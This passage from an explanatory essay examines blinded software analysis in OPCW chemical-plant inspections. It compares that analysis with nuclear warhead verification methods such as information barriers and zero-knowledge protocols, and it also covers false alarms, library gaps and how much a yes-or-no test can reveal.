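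A company can try to settle such details in advance. For each Schedule 2 site, the US government negotiates a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets out the inspection procedures, unless the company and the OPCW agree that they do not need one. The company can help prepare for the negotiations, observe them where possible and comment on the agreement before the government concludes it.

For other kinds of information, the company has to identify what is confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns that US officials will not otherwise treat it as confidential. This works for a document or a piece of equipment, which staff can point out before the inspectors reach it. Listing every revealing impurity in a waste tank would be much harder, and the general limit on sample analysis means the company doesn't have to.

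### What goes into the report

The inspectors have 24 hours after the inspection to produce their preliminary findings. For each sample, the OPCW's template has a table for the identification number, date and time, sampling point and sample type, and a second table for the analytical method and result. In the main text, the inspectors explain why each sample mattered and discuss any undeclared scheduled chemicals they found. They also report any false positive and explain how they ruled it out.

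This format leaves no obvious place for the names of unrelated chemicals, but the template refers readers to a separate analytical report. A company would want to check that report especially carefully, because a printed chromatogram or a spectrum of an unidentified component could reveal what the software had kept off the screen.

The authority and the plant's staff read a draft of the preliminary findings. They can correct mistakes, and in the UK they can also point out sensitive business information and suggest changes. The company agrees the document's confidentiality level, which determines how the OPCW must store and handle it. One level is called "restricted", which is unrelated to the instrument's restricted mode. The team leader and a representative of the inspected state then sign two copies, one for each side, and the plant also receives a copy. The state's representative signs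 under the words "Notice taken", which acknowledges the findings without necessarily accepting them.

After the team leaves, its leader discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may revise them before the OPCW issues a final report, usually within two weeks. The state can comment on the final report, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can record their own observations in an annex. The UK government advises companies to compare the final report with the preliminary one.

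### What the inspectors take away

Once the reporting is finished, the UK authority checks the team's equipment to confirm that the inspectors have erased all computer hard drives and are not taking away any information or documents without the plant's full consent. The inspectors need their data until they have written the findings, so they may keep the full record for several days before deleting it.

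Erasing a drive protects the host's data less well than keeping the drive on site. Specialists can often recover files after ordinary deletion, so the value of the check depends on how the inspectors erase the drive and how closely the authority's adviser examines it. The host can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the GC-MS's removable disk. The OPCW's report template has a table for equipment that either side has asked to leave behind or destroy. Under the template, inspectors must also report any problems with hard drives, USB devices or printers.

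The inspectors' legal protections complicate such checks. The American Chemical Society notes that their privileges and immunities cover their records, equipment and any samples they take. The authority therefore presumably relies on the team's cooperation when it examines a drive.

Inspectors' notebooks have caused a similar problem. The Conference of the States Parties, in which all the member states meet, allowed inspected facilities to copy the notebooks to protect business secrets. Thränert and Tucker argued that this conflicted with the immunity of inspection records and could make inspectors less willing to report violations. A company may reasonably want to know whether an inspector has written down an unrelated chemical, but the same copy would show a cheating government what the inspectors found suspicious and how much they had worked out.

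### How often do inspectors take samples?

For several years after the Convention took effect, inspectors rarely took samples at industrial sites. Member states objected to the cost, the complicated logistics and the risk to trade secrets. AMDIS was available but did not remove these objections, and software could not have resolved the ones about cost and logistics.

In July 2006 the OPCW began an 18-month trial to increase sampling at Schedule 2 plants. By the end of June 2007 it had carried out six inspections with sampling, including at plants in China, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By comparison, inspectors had made 385 visits to Schedule 2 sites over the Convention's first decade. Thränert and Tucker reported that the OPCW then planned about ten inspections with sampling a year, a number limited by money and staff.

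It came close to that rate. Gregg counted 68 sampling missions at Schedule 2 sites by July 2014. If the total includes the six from the trial's first year, the OPCW averaged just under nine a year over the next seven years. The laboratory's poster gives eight to ten a year.

Sampling at any one company was therefore unlikely in a given year. Member states had declared 469 Schedule 2 sites by mid-2007, and at ten a year it would take about 47 years to sample at all of them. The odds vary by site, because some are too small for routine inspection and the OPCW considers risk when choosing which sites to inspect. UK companies with Schedule 2 sites can expect an inspection every three to four years, but the authority says sampling happens only occasionally.

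The OPCW has since extended sampling to more types of site. Gregg's count covers only Schedule 2 sites, but according to the UK guide, inspectors also take samples at Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities. The guide dates from 2023 or later, since it names a government department created that year. In 2007, Thränert and Tucker had recommended sampling at other chemical production facilities, at least those that could easily switch to making weapons.

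The total number of industry inspections is also due to rise. In November 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that provides for a return to 241 in 2027. If the OPCW still took samples on about ten visits a year, those visits would make up roughly 4 per cent of the total. More recent sampling numbers should be in the verification chapter of the OPCW's annual reports, such as OPCW (2025), which covers 2024.

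Neither Gregg's count nor the poster's annual figure separates blinded runs from open ones, so neither shows how often companies choose blinded mode.

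## What does blinded mode miss or get wrong?

In blinded mode, an inspector sees either the name of a scheduled chemical or no match, and both results can mislead. The name may be wrong, because some harmless chemicals have mass spectra very similar to those of scheduled ones. When there is no match, the sample may still contain a scheduled chemical that isn't in the library, or a poison that no schedule lists.

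A false alarm causes more trouble during the inspection than a missed chemical does, but it prompts a second look. If the software misses a chemical, the screen looks the same as it would for a clean sample, so nobody has a reason to check.

### False alarms

A false alarm at a chemical plant can become a diplomatic problem, because it looks as if a member state is hiding a warfare agent or one of its ingredients. In a poster, the OPCW laboratory calls false positives and impurities from industrial processes the biggest challenge in sampling and analysis. It also describes chemical analysis as "unambiguous evidence" of scheduled chemicals, which is true only after someone has confirmed the match.

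According to Mallard, nobody could assess the risk of false alarms until the OPCW had its official database, instrument and software in place. In 2008 he published a preliminary assessment, in which he compared the OPCW's reference spectra with those in NIST's general library to look for unscheduled chemicals that could be mistaken for scheduled ones.

Schedule 1 chemicals accounted for the most false matches. These matches are also the most serious, since a company has almost no innocent reason to possess a Schedule 1 chemical. Most of them involved the family of nerve agents that includes sarin, followed by the family that includes VX.

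Mallard concluded that measured retention indices, or even estimated ones, would eliminate every false match he had found in the sarin family. False matches were less likely in the VX family, but chemists had too few retention data to be sure of eliminating them.

This result favours blinded mode, because the software can check the timing without showing the inspector anything more. But not every OCAD entry has a retention index. In 2014 the database held about 5,200 mass spectra but only 4,500 retention indices (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The difference of 700 only roughly indicates how many compounds lacked an index, because a compound can have more than one spectrum.

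Mallard also compared clean reference spectra, but samples from a plant are messier. Stein warned that stray fragments from other compounds can push a true match below the threshold or help to create a false one. His program, AMDIS, is slightly biased towards false alarms because it keeps a second spectrum for a compound, which gives the compound another chance to match the wrong library entry. Stein accepted this risk because he wanted at least one good spectrum of every compound.

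None of this shows how often false alarms occur in real inspections, which depends on what the plants make. But if violations are rare, even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, inspectors analyse 1,000 samples, five of which contain an undeclared scheduled chemical. If the software finds all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it raises about 15 alarms, ten of them false. The OPCW takes samples so rarely that it would need a long time to learn the software's true error rate from experience.

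### Scheduled chemicals that the library lacks

No library can be complete, because some schedule entries cover whole families of molecules. The sarin family has hundreds of members. Blum and Mamidanna, who both worked at the OPCW laboratory, pointed out that one Schedule 2 entry covers an infinite number of chemicals. The OPCW acknowledges in its poster that the OCAD may lack the chemical a plant is making.

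A blinded run with no match therefore shows only that the software did not detect any chemical in its library. An inspector who writes "no scheduled chemicals present" in the report claims more than the evidence supports.

It is hard to say how much the library's gaps matter in practice. It covers a very small share of possible molecules, but chemists have never made most of those molecules, and many would be useless as weapons. The library needs to cover the chemicals that someone might realistically produce, and we can't tell from its size whether it does.

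In a UN-sponsored test of laboratories before the treaty, Canada's Defence Research Establishment Suffield ran an open analysis of 29 samples, reportedly from an inspection of a Schedule 3 plant. Its chemists confirmed that the plant had made dichlorvos, an insecticide, and identified more than 20 compounds, including a group of previously unreported chemicals that the draft Convention would have scheduled. A library of known spectra might well have had no entry for these chemicals, in which case blinded software would not have reported them.

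But the same exercise could worry a plant owner. To find that one group of chemicals, the Canadian laboratory identified much of what else was in the samples, including material that the treaty did not cover.

The OPCW expects its designated laboratories to identify chemicals missing from the library. Blum and Mamidanna say that the chemicals in its proficiency tests, which laboratories must take at least once a year, are often absent from every spectral database. The laboratories work out the structure by combining several kinds of instrument, and they often make a small amount of the suspected chemical for comparison. An inspector in open mode has far less equipment but can still notice a large unexplained peak and ask the company about it, whereas an inspector in blinded mode doesn't know the peak exists.

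### Poisons that no schedule lists

If a plant is making a toxic chemical that appears on no schedule, the software isn't set up to look for it. The Convention still bans the chemical if it is meant as a weapon. Adding more scheduled chemicals to the library won't close this gap.

Thränert and Tucker criticised the schedules on these grounds in 2007. The negotiators had limited Schedule 1 to agents and precursors with a known history as weapons, so most of the listed agents were more than 20 years old when the treaty took effect. The list left out most of the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed in the 1970s and 1980s. It also left out incapacitating drugs such as fentanyl, and many toxins. The gap is smaller than it may sound, because only a small fraction of highly toxic chemicals are stable enough, and cheap enough to make in quantity, to serve as weapons.

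The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing the schedules, but member states had shown little interest in using it. Thränert and Tucker gave several reasons. Adding a new agent to the schedules could alert terrorists and hostile governments to it. Even the simplified procedure is slow, and once it is under way, some states might try to remove chemicals. Chemists also invent new compounds much faster than diplomats could list them.

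This changed only after March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's Director-General asked his Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, for advice on new types of nerve agent, and the board replied that July. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. The additions took effect in June 2020, at least three decades after Soviet scientists developed the Novichoks.

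Even then, inspectors could not necessarily detect the new chemicals. Software can search for a chemical only if someone has measured its spectrum, and few laboratories had worked with these agents. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) found that significant gaps in the information on all four entries were limiting the work of OPCW staff and the designated laboratories. The board asked member states to share analytical data on the chemicals, their precursors and their breakdown products.

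The target list therefore fell behind the threat twice, first while governments decided whether to name the chemicals and again while chemists gathered the data. Updating the list also doesn't help with old samples if the inspectors erased their drives. They can't search the results of a 2015 visit for a chemical added to the schedules in 2020. The host may still have the instrument's disk, but a host with something to hide is unlikely to hand it over.

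Some of these gaps come from the limits of routine inspections rather than from blinded mode. On a routine visit, software that ignores everything except scheduled chemicals does what the treaty requires. Some dangerous chemicals are also made at plants that get no routine inspection, blinded or open, because they make too little to require a declaration. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board noted that more and more plants make organic chemicals in small volumes. Their products include powerful opioids for anaesthesia and toxins for cancer treatment, which the group thought could be highly relevant to the Convention.

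### Checking a doubtful match

An inspector in open mode can check a doubtful match by comparing the measured and reference spectra fragment by fragment, seeing whether another compound overlapped with the suspect one, and searching a general library for a harmless chemical that fits better. They can also look through the rest of the sample for starting materials and by-products, because a plant that had made the chemical would probably have left traces of them. An inspector in blinded mode sees only the name of the chemical and whatever supporting figures the security level allows. Many of the starting materials and by-products are unscheduled, so blinding hides evidence that could confirm the match or clear the company.

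A proper check can take a lot of work. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes an OPCW proficiency test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the designated laboratories. A GC-MS run on one sample detected an unknown compound. The compound had an excellent match in the NIST library, with a score of 947 out of 999, and the software gave the match a probability of 85 per cent.

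The chemists made the chemical that the library had matched to the unknown compound and ran it on the same instrument. It came out at a different time from the unknown compound and had a different spectrum, so the identification was wrong. An earlier hint was that the unknown compound had not reacted with a standard laboratory reagent as the matched chemical should have. The chemists used other kinds of mass spectrometry to find the compound's weight and formula, which suggested a different molecule made of the same atoms. They made that molecule, and its time and spectrum matched those of the unknown compound. A nuclear magnetic resonance test, which shows how the atoms in a molecule are arranged, also supported the new identification.

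The software gave the wrong name because an entry in its library was incorrect. The chemists got the same wrong name when they searched for the spectrum of the correct chemical. Repeating the original search would only have produced the same mistake. The correct chemical, a breakdown product of mustard agent, is not on any schedule, but laboratories in the test still had to report it.

Blinded software searches OCAD, not NIST's general library, and specialists review every OCAD entry before the OPCW accepts it. An error like this should therefore be less likely in an inspection. But if one got through, an inspector in blinded mode would have almost no chance of noticing it.

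When a match is doubtful, the simplest response is to repeat the run, and the team has plenty of material to do so. A second run, with a blank run before it to check that the instrument is clean, can expose contamination or a temporary fault. But if a harmless chemical resembles a scheduled one, it will produce the same spectrum and the same false match again. Running a pure sample of the suspected chemical would be a much better test, but a team can hardly bring pure samples of thousands of chemicals to a plant.

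The company and the inspectors could also agree to open the data, though not necessarily the whole file. AMDIS has already separated the suspect compound's spectrum from the rest of the data, so in principle the inspectors could look at only that spectrum. If the match were false, the company would have revealed a single unscheduled chemical. Most innocent companies would probably accept this to keep a nerve agent's name out of the inspection report. A refusal would look suspicious but would not prove guilt, since the compound might be the intermediate the company most wanted to protect.

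Analysis by designated laboratories is the most reliable option. At least two of them examine the sample, so the result does not depend on one laboratory's competence or politics. Blum and Mamidanna explain that a laboratory that reports one false positive in a proficiency test fails the test and loses its designation. In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries, according to *Hydrolysis-based degradation of organophosphorus nerve agents and simulants*.

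This is also the most intrusive option for the company. The OPCW could ask the laboratories to report only on the suspect chemical, but that would not limit what their chemists see in the data. The analysis takes time, and the accusation stays unresolved until the results arrive.

All these options are used only after the software flags something. If blinded software misses a chemical because its library has no entry for it, nobody asks for a second run, and the reserve portions of the sample are unlikely to be sent away for analysis. The OPCW could find out how often this happens by sending away a few samples in which the software found nothing. Companies would presumably object to facing the most intrusive kind of analysis after passing the test.

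### Should inspectors see more?

Thränert and Tucker argued that blinding "does not matter a great deal" in routine inspections of Schedule 2 sites. They thought it would be a problem in challenge inspections and in investigations of the alleged use of chemical weapons, where inspectors would need to look for a wide range of toxic chemicals, including unscheduled ones.

The OPCW laboratory's poster lists restricted mode as a limitation and links it to the businesses that ask for it, so the criticism covers routine industry inspections. The laboratory has a better argument here than Thränert and Tucker. They are right that inspectors on routine visits do not need to find unscheduled chemicals, but the library also lacks many of the scheduled chemicals that inspectors are there to find, and blinding prevents inspectors from noticing them by eye.

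There is less disagreement about investigations of alleged use. According to the poster, analysis in these cases is not limited to scheduled chemicals and can cover substances not in the OCAD. The 2015 working group reached a similar view after OPCW laboratories analysed samples for the United Nations investigation in Syria in 2013. The laboratories received far more samples than in a proficiency test, many containing the same chemicals, and were under pressure to report quickly. The group recommended that future tests include a broader range of chemicals and concentrations.

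In 2023 the Scientific Advisory Board asked the OPCW to keep expanding the database with data on riot control agents, toxins, precursors of the new Schedule 1 chemicals, and chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The board wanted these data mainly for the designated laboratories. If the OPCW also loaded them onto the instruments that inspectors take to plants, blinded mode could find more threats without showing anyone the raw data.

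A longer target list would change what a company agrees to when it accepts a blinded analysis. If the list included chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as many medicines do, the analysis could reveal a drug that the company was developing in secret. But entries for harmless chemicals that resemble nerve agents would protect companies from false alarms. The OPCW could limit the disclosure by letting the software compare samples against these entries without displaying their names.

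Companies and their governments have good reasons to want the present limit. An open search on a routine visit would raise questions about chemicals unrelated to the Convention, and the company would have to answer them or leave the inspectors wondering. A government might also worry that inspectors from a rival country would use an open search to look for unrelated information.

The limit may also help inspectors get samples. Member states resisted sampling for years, partly because of trade secrets, and some could obstruct it again if the OPCW insisted on open analysis. A blinded result with known gaps is better than no sample. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because sampling increased after the OPCW began campaigning for it, and nobody can say how much blinding contributed.

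The case for the limit is weaker in a challenge inspection. Inspectors are there because another state has made a specific accusation, and a determined violator could have chosen a chemical that isn't on the target list, so a blinded run that found nothing would do little to settle the accusation. Thränert and Tucker note that numerous trial inspections have shown how a site can protect its secrets in other ways, such as covering equipment and switching off computers. These measures don't hide what is in a sample, so a company would still lose some protection under open analysis.

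### What an investigation needs

After an attack, investigators want to know more than which chemical was used. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (April 2026), by another working group of the Scientific Advisory Board, describes what else chemical analysis might tell them: how someone made the substance and from which starting materials, how it was stored, how the attackers spread it, and whether samples from two incidents came from the same source.

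Identifying the main chemical often doesn't settle these questions, because sarin is the same molecule whoever makes it. Investigators therefore look at impurities, which can point to a production route or link two batches. Trace elements and isotope ratios can give further clues to the origin. The working group recommended that laboratories consider a wide range of instruments, since one sample can carry many kinds of evidence.

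Blinded mode removes almost all of this. The same sort of impurities that would let a competitor reconstruct a company's process also let an investigator reconstruct a weapon-maker's. No setting could keep them for the investigator while hiding them from a rival with access to the same file. The OPCW can only decide case by case whether confidentiality or the investigation matters more, and for a suspected attack the investigation clearly does.

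More data will not necessarily produce answers, though. The working group warned that chemical attacks are rare, so investigators have few known samples to compare a new one with. Without a good reference collection, they may not be able to tell whether an unusual impurity points to a particular producer or is common in that kind of synthesis. Laboratories' skills are another limit. The OPCW once added an optional sample to its proficiency tests to encourage this kind of work, but few laboratories took part. The group suggested trying again with a realistic scenario, specific questions and more time.

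Secrecy causes problems here too, even though the laboratories can see everything in a sample. Data on warfare agents are sensitive, and restrictions on sharing them leave chemists with less data to develop and test their methods. The group wants the OPCW to build a shared forensic database, and its plans cover who would control the data and how to anonymize them.

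## Why would both sides trust software that hides the data?

Before trusting blinded software, the host, which may be a company or a government, must be sure that no information leaves except the agreed answer. The inspector must be sure that the answer is true and describes the real object. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the same two requirements in nuclear inspections as "seemingly in opposition to each other".

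In nuclear arms control, certification is the host's check that a device gives away no secrets, and authentication is the inspector's check that the device works as designed and that its readings are genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston use the terms this way in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

Making one check easier often makes the other harder. An inspector could authenticate a device quickly by looking at its raw data, but the host wants to hide that data. Custody causes a similar conflict. If the inspectors keep the device between visits, the host may suspect that they have added a hidden memory chip. If the host keeps it, the inspectors may suspect that someone has rigged it to show the right answer.

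*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom on verifying the dismantlement of warheads, distinguishes trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence rests on evidence. Two states can trust each other very little and still be confident that they would catch a violation. Confidence in a blinded test therefore depends on how much evidence each side can gather for itself.

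### What each side can check at a chemical plant

OPCW inspectors bring their own instrument, so the host needs some protection against a rigged one. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site defines approved equipment as devices that the OPCW's permanent staff have certified. The host can examine the equipment when it arrives and, under the rules quoted in the OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment*, may exclude any item that does not match the approved description or lacks its authentication documents.

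The inspectors need protection too, since their equipment spends several days on someone else's property. According to the UK government, the equipment travels in sealed bags, and the inspectors lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it, including overnight. A broken seal would show that somebody had entered the room.

These checks work better for the hardware than for the software. A technical adviser can compare a model number with a list, but that doesn't show what the program does with the data. The host has to rely on the OPCW's certification and on keeping or wiping the disk afterwards.

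The chemists' calibration mixture gives the inspectors more direct evidence. They know what is in it, so they can see whether the instrument finds the right chemicals at the right times. This check matters because a company that is cheating would benefit from an instrument that fails without anyone noticing. But the mixture contains only a few chemicals, so it can't show that the software would recognise every entry in the library. It also can't show the host whether the software leaks confidential data.

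Both sides can see the reference data, because the OPCW makes its database available to member states. A government could use it with the free version of AMDIS to test a company's samples before the inspectors come. This would give an honest company time to prepare an explanation for a likely false alarm, but it would also let a dishonest one find out whether the library contained its product.

The sample itself is the best evidence, because a laboratory can retest a reserve portion with different instruments and software. The inspectors therefore don't have to prove that AMDIS is flawless. Retesting also makes it risky to rig the instrument, although the risk is small if nobody retests samples that appear clean.

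Reserve portions matter even more when on-site analysis uses the inspected state's equipment, which the OPCW has said is possible. The host then has little reason to fear a hidden chip, but the inspectors have much more reason to fear a rigged result.

### Barriers around a plutonium measurement

Nuclear inspectors cannot take a sample of a warhead away for a second analysis, so nearly all their confidence has to come from the device. This has made the device much harder to design.

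The usual proposal is an information barrier. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes this as a combination of technology and procedures that keeps classified information from the inspectors while helping them check the host's declarations. Blinded mode is the same general type of barrier.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such a device in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to check plutonium from weapons programmes without learning how the weapons worked. The device would answer three yes-or-no questions about a sealed container:

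- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?
- Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum?

The ratio distinguishes weapons material from most plutonium made in power reactors. To answer the questions, the device combined a gamma-ray spectrometer, which identifies the types of plutonium, with a neutron counter, which is needed to work out the mass.

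Langner and colleagues describe how the design protected the host. The computers had no hard drives and held classified data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. They ran programs from chips that nobody could rewrite. Operators had a few switches and no keyboard. Shielding blocked stray signals, and a separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cut the power if anyone tried to get inside during a classified measurement.

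The design gave inspectors an open mode as well as a secure one. In open mode, they could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was in use, so a cheating host could not simply program it to give accurate results only when inspectors could see the data.

American scientists demonstrated a related prototype to Russian visitors in 2000. They measured two unclassified plutonium sources in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. The Russians then chose one of the two sources, and the Americans measured it again in secure mode. If the yes-or-no answers had differed from those in open mode, the visitors would have known that the two modes worked differently.

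The test sources were a weak point. Inspectors could fully examine only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the material in a weapon. A device that was accurate on the test sources could therefore be wrong on a real weapon.

Hiding the data also made the equipment harder to repair. Two early prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the display showed only whether the system was working. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested that the host alone might read the error codes, through a link that carried data only outwards. This would help with repairs, but the inspectors would have to accept that the host knew more about the fault than they did.

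Smith's *AVNG* describes the final system as a joint design that a Russian institute built and demonstrated with American funding. This protected Russian secrets well, but it also meant that the country under inspection had built the inspectors' instrument.

The UK and Norway tried to solve this problem by designing a barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the UK could not share warhead data with it. The UK government said the team began with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of plutonium so that both sides could discuss every part of the design.

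By 2012 the prototype could test real plutonium, and the team tried it on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It gave a pass or fail on the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. The team then improved the calculation and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised standards.

The team also wrote the software in both Ada and assembly code, with the same mathematics, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but another program has to translate it for the machine. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions. Norway and the United Kingdom recommended that future devices be designed jointly, but stressed that theirs was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

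Even perfect software has to run on a chip. A modern chip can contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden circuit. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built an information barrier without digital chips, using about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart.

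The system fires neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive during two agreed intervals. Neutrons of different energies arrive at different times, and each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the counts depend on what the object contains. The raw signal passes through only 15 of its parts. In the laboratory, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

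The method makes the device much easier to check, but Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part in the factory or during shipping. They also did not cover the detector, the cables or the power supply, any of which could be a better place to cheat.

### Checking attributes or matching a template

The plutonium devices check attributes, which are properties that both sides agree a warhead should have. The host doesn't have to provide a genuine warhead for comparison. But Glaser and colleagues point out that once the thresholds are set, the host knows which diversions the test will miss. For example, if the minimum is 500 grams of plutonium and a weapon contains 4 kilograms, the host could remove 3.4 kilograms and still get a "yes".

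The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe is genuine. This can reveal missing material and distinguish one type of warhead from another. But if the template is a fake, every matching fake will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence (2017)* stresses that the value of every measurement depends on an authentic template. Inspectors could solve this by picking the template from a missile in active service, since a state is unlikely to have put fakes on its own missiles.

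Chemical inspections also match templates, but both sides can examine these templates, which are the spectra in the OPCW's database. The plant's own product and everything else in the sample are secret. Warhead inspectors have a harder job because both the template and the object are secret.

The hosts also want different results. A government dismantling a warhead wants a match and could cheat with a device that always reports one, so inspectors need to make sure that the device rejects fakes. A chemical company wants no match, so inspectors need to make sure that the device isn't stuck on "no" and will find a scheduled chemical when one is present.

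### A comparison that never records the secret

An information barrier has to protect secret data after measuring them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret data at all. The method draws on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else.

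The same three researchers had earlier explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and the two buckets in each pair hold the same large, random number of marbles. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles the buckets already held.

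For warheads, the marbles become bubbles. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to produce

preload = N(max) − N(ref)

bubbles, where N(max) is an agreed total and N(ref) is the number that the reference warhead would add at that position. If N(max) is 1,200 and the reference would add 700, the host preloads 500. An identical warhead brings the total to 1,200, the same as if nothing had been in the way of the beam. A fake that let through more neutrons might add 900 and bring it to 1,400.

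If the item is genuine, every detector should therefore show about 1,200, with some random variation. The inspector could have predicted that before the test, so she learns nothing about the design. The random variation must not reveal anything either. Ideally, its size depends only on the total, so it is the same for any genuine warhead.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares a set of detectors for every item, including the reference warhead, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculated that with n items the host's chance of getting away with it is at most

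1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. With ten items and a β of 0.1, this comes to 0.19. That is quite high for a nuclear treaty, but repeating the test with new detectors and a new random choice reduces it. For a simple test with one reference and one other item, Glaser (2015) gave confidence levels of 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

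Philippe and colleagues built a small version with seven detectors and used blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. The matching object produced no differences larger than chance would explain. Three of the four altered objects stood out clearly. The fourth, which had aluminium in place of one steel block, was less obvious. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3 per cent of the time. For such cases, the team suggested a stricter test or more repetitions. The experiment used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it showed that the principle works but not that the method could catch a sophisticated fake.

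The secrecy also depends on the host's honesty. If the item and the preload don't match, the bubble counts begin to reveal features of the item. That gives the host a reason not to cheat, but an honest host that made a mistake with the preload could expose a real secret.

More recent work applies cryptography to records as well as objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads (2025)* describes a prototype for tracking warheads in which a state commits to its records in coded form and later proves that they comply with a treaty without showing operational details. The proof covers only the records, so inspectors would still need to check that the records match the actual warheads.

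### How much can a yes-or-no answer give away?

Information theory can put a limit on what a test reveals. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A run that returns k yes-or-no answers has 2^k possible results, so on average it can reveal at most k bits. After n runs, the limit is

total information ≤ n × k bits

The Trilateral Initiative's device gave three yes-or-no answers about each container, so it could reveal up to 3 bits per container, or 3,000 bits across a thousand containers.

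The real amount is usually smaller, because the inspector already expects a certain answer. If p is the probability of a "yes", the average information in one answer is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If an inspector thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of finding a scheduled chemical, a yes-or-no result gives her only 0.08 bits of information on average. If she were already certain of the answer, it would give her none. The ideal bubble test reveals nothing about an honest host's warhead because the result is known in advance. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols (2018)* also uses information theory to study how much such tests disclose.

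Extra details raise the limit quickly. The table uses a hypothetical chemical test that has a library of 5,000 entries and reports at most one match.

| What the inspector sees | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything matched | 2 | 1 bit |
| The name of the match, or "none" | 5,001 | 12.3 bits |
| A match score from 80 to 100 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| A retention index within 20 units of the expected value | 41 | 5.4 bits |
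| The amount, as a whole percentage from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| One of 15 error messages, or none | 16 | 4 bits |

A test that showed everything below the first row could reveal up to about 33 bits, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. If it could report any number of matches, the names alone could reveal up to 5,000 bits, although no real sample would contain anywhere near 5,000 scheduled chemicals.

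All this is still tiny compared with the raw data. A 40-minute run that records 500 fragment masses every second produces 1.2 million signal strengths. But one bit that confirms a rival's guess about a secret catalyst could be worth more than thousands of bits of instrument noise. Error messages can also reveal information, which is easy to overlook. A warning that the detector has overloaded shows the inspector that something in the sample is very concentrated, even if nothing matched.

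A count can reveal more than a yes-or-no answer. Kowitt and colleagues show their device displaying a count of 11,699, which takes 14 binary digits to write. A count that size varies randomly by about its square root, or 108, so roughly half the digits are noise and the other half could carry information about the object. Limiting the output to two counts therefore isn't enough to protect a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also put a sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector can compare the counts from two objects behind the same sheet but can't easily work out what either count means.

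The biggest leak would come from letting the inspector choose the questions. Suppose a company uses one of 1,024 possible catalysts and the software reports only whether something on the target list is present. An inspector who could change the list would put half the catalysts on it, run the test, and keep halving the remaining candidates this way. Ten runs would identify the catalyst. The same method works with thresholds. If a weapon contains up to 8 kilograms of plutonium, ten questions about whether the mass is above a chosen figure would narrow it to a range of about 8 grams.

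Repeating the same question can also reveal more than a single answer. Because measurements vary, an object close to the threshold will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the object passes 69 times out of 100, its true value is probably about half a standard deviation above the threshold. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on the number of runs beforehand and reporting only one combined answer.

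### Conditions for a blinded test

The chemical and nuclear cases suggest nine conditions that would apply to a blinded test of any object, including a file or a computer program:

1. Both sides agree beforehand what the test will look for, where any thresholds lie and how many times it can run. Neither can change these alone.

2. The output has a fixed format and a known maximum size. The limit covers scores, error messages, timing and anything else that the inspector can observe.

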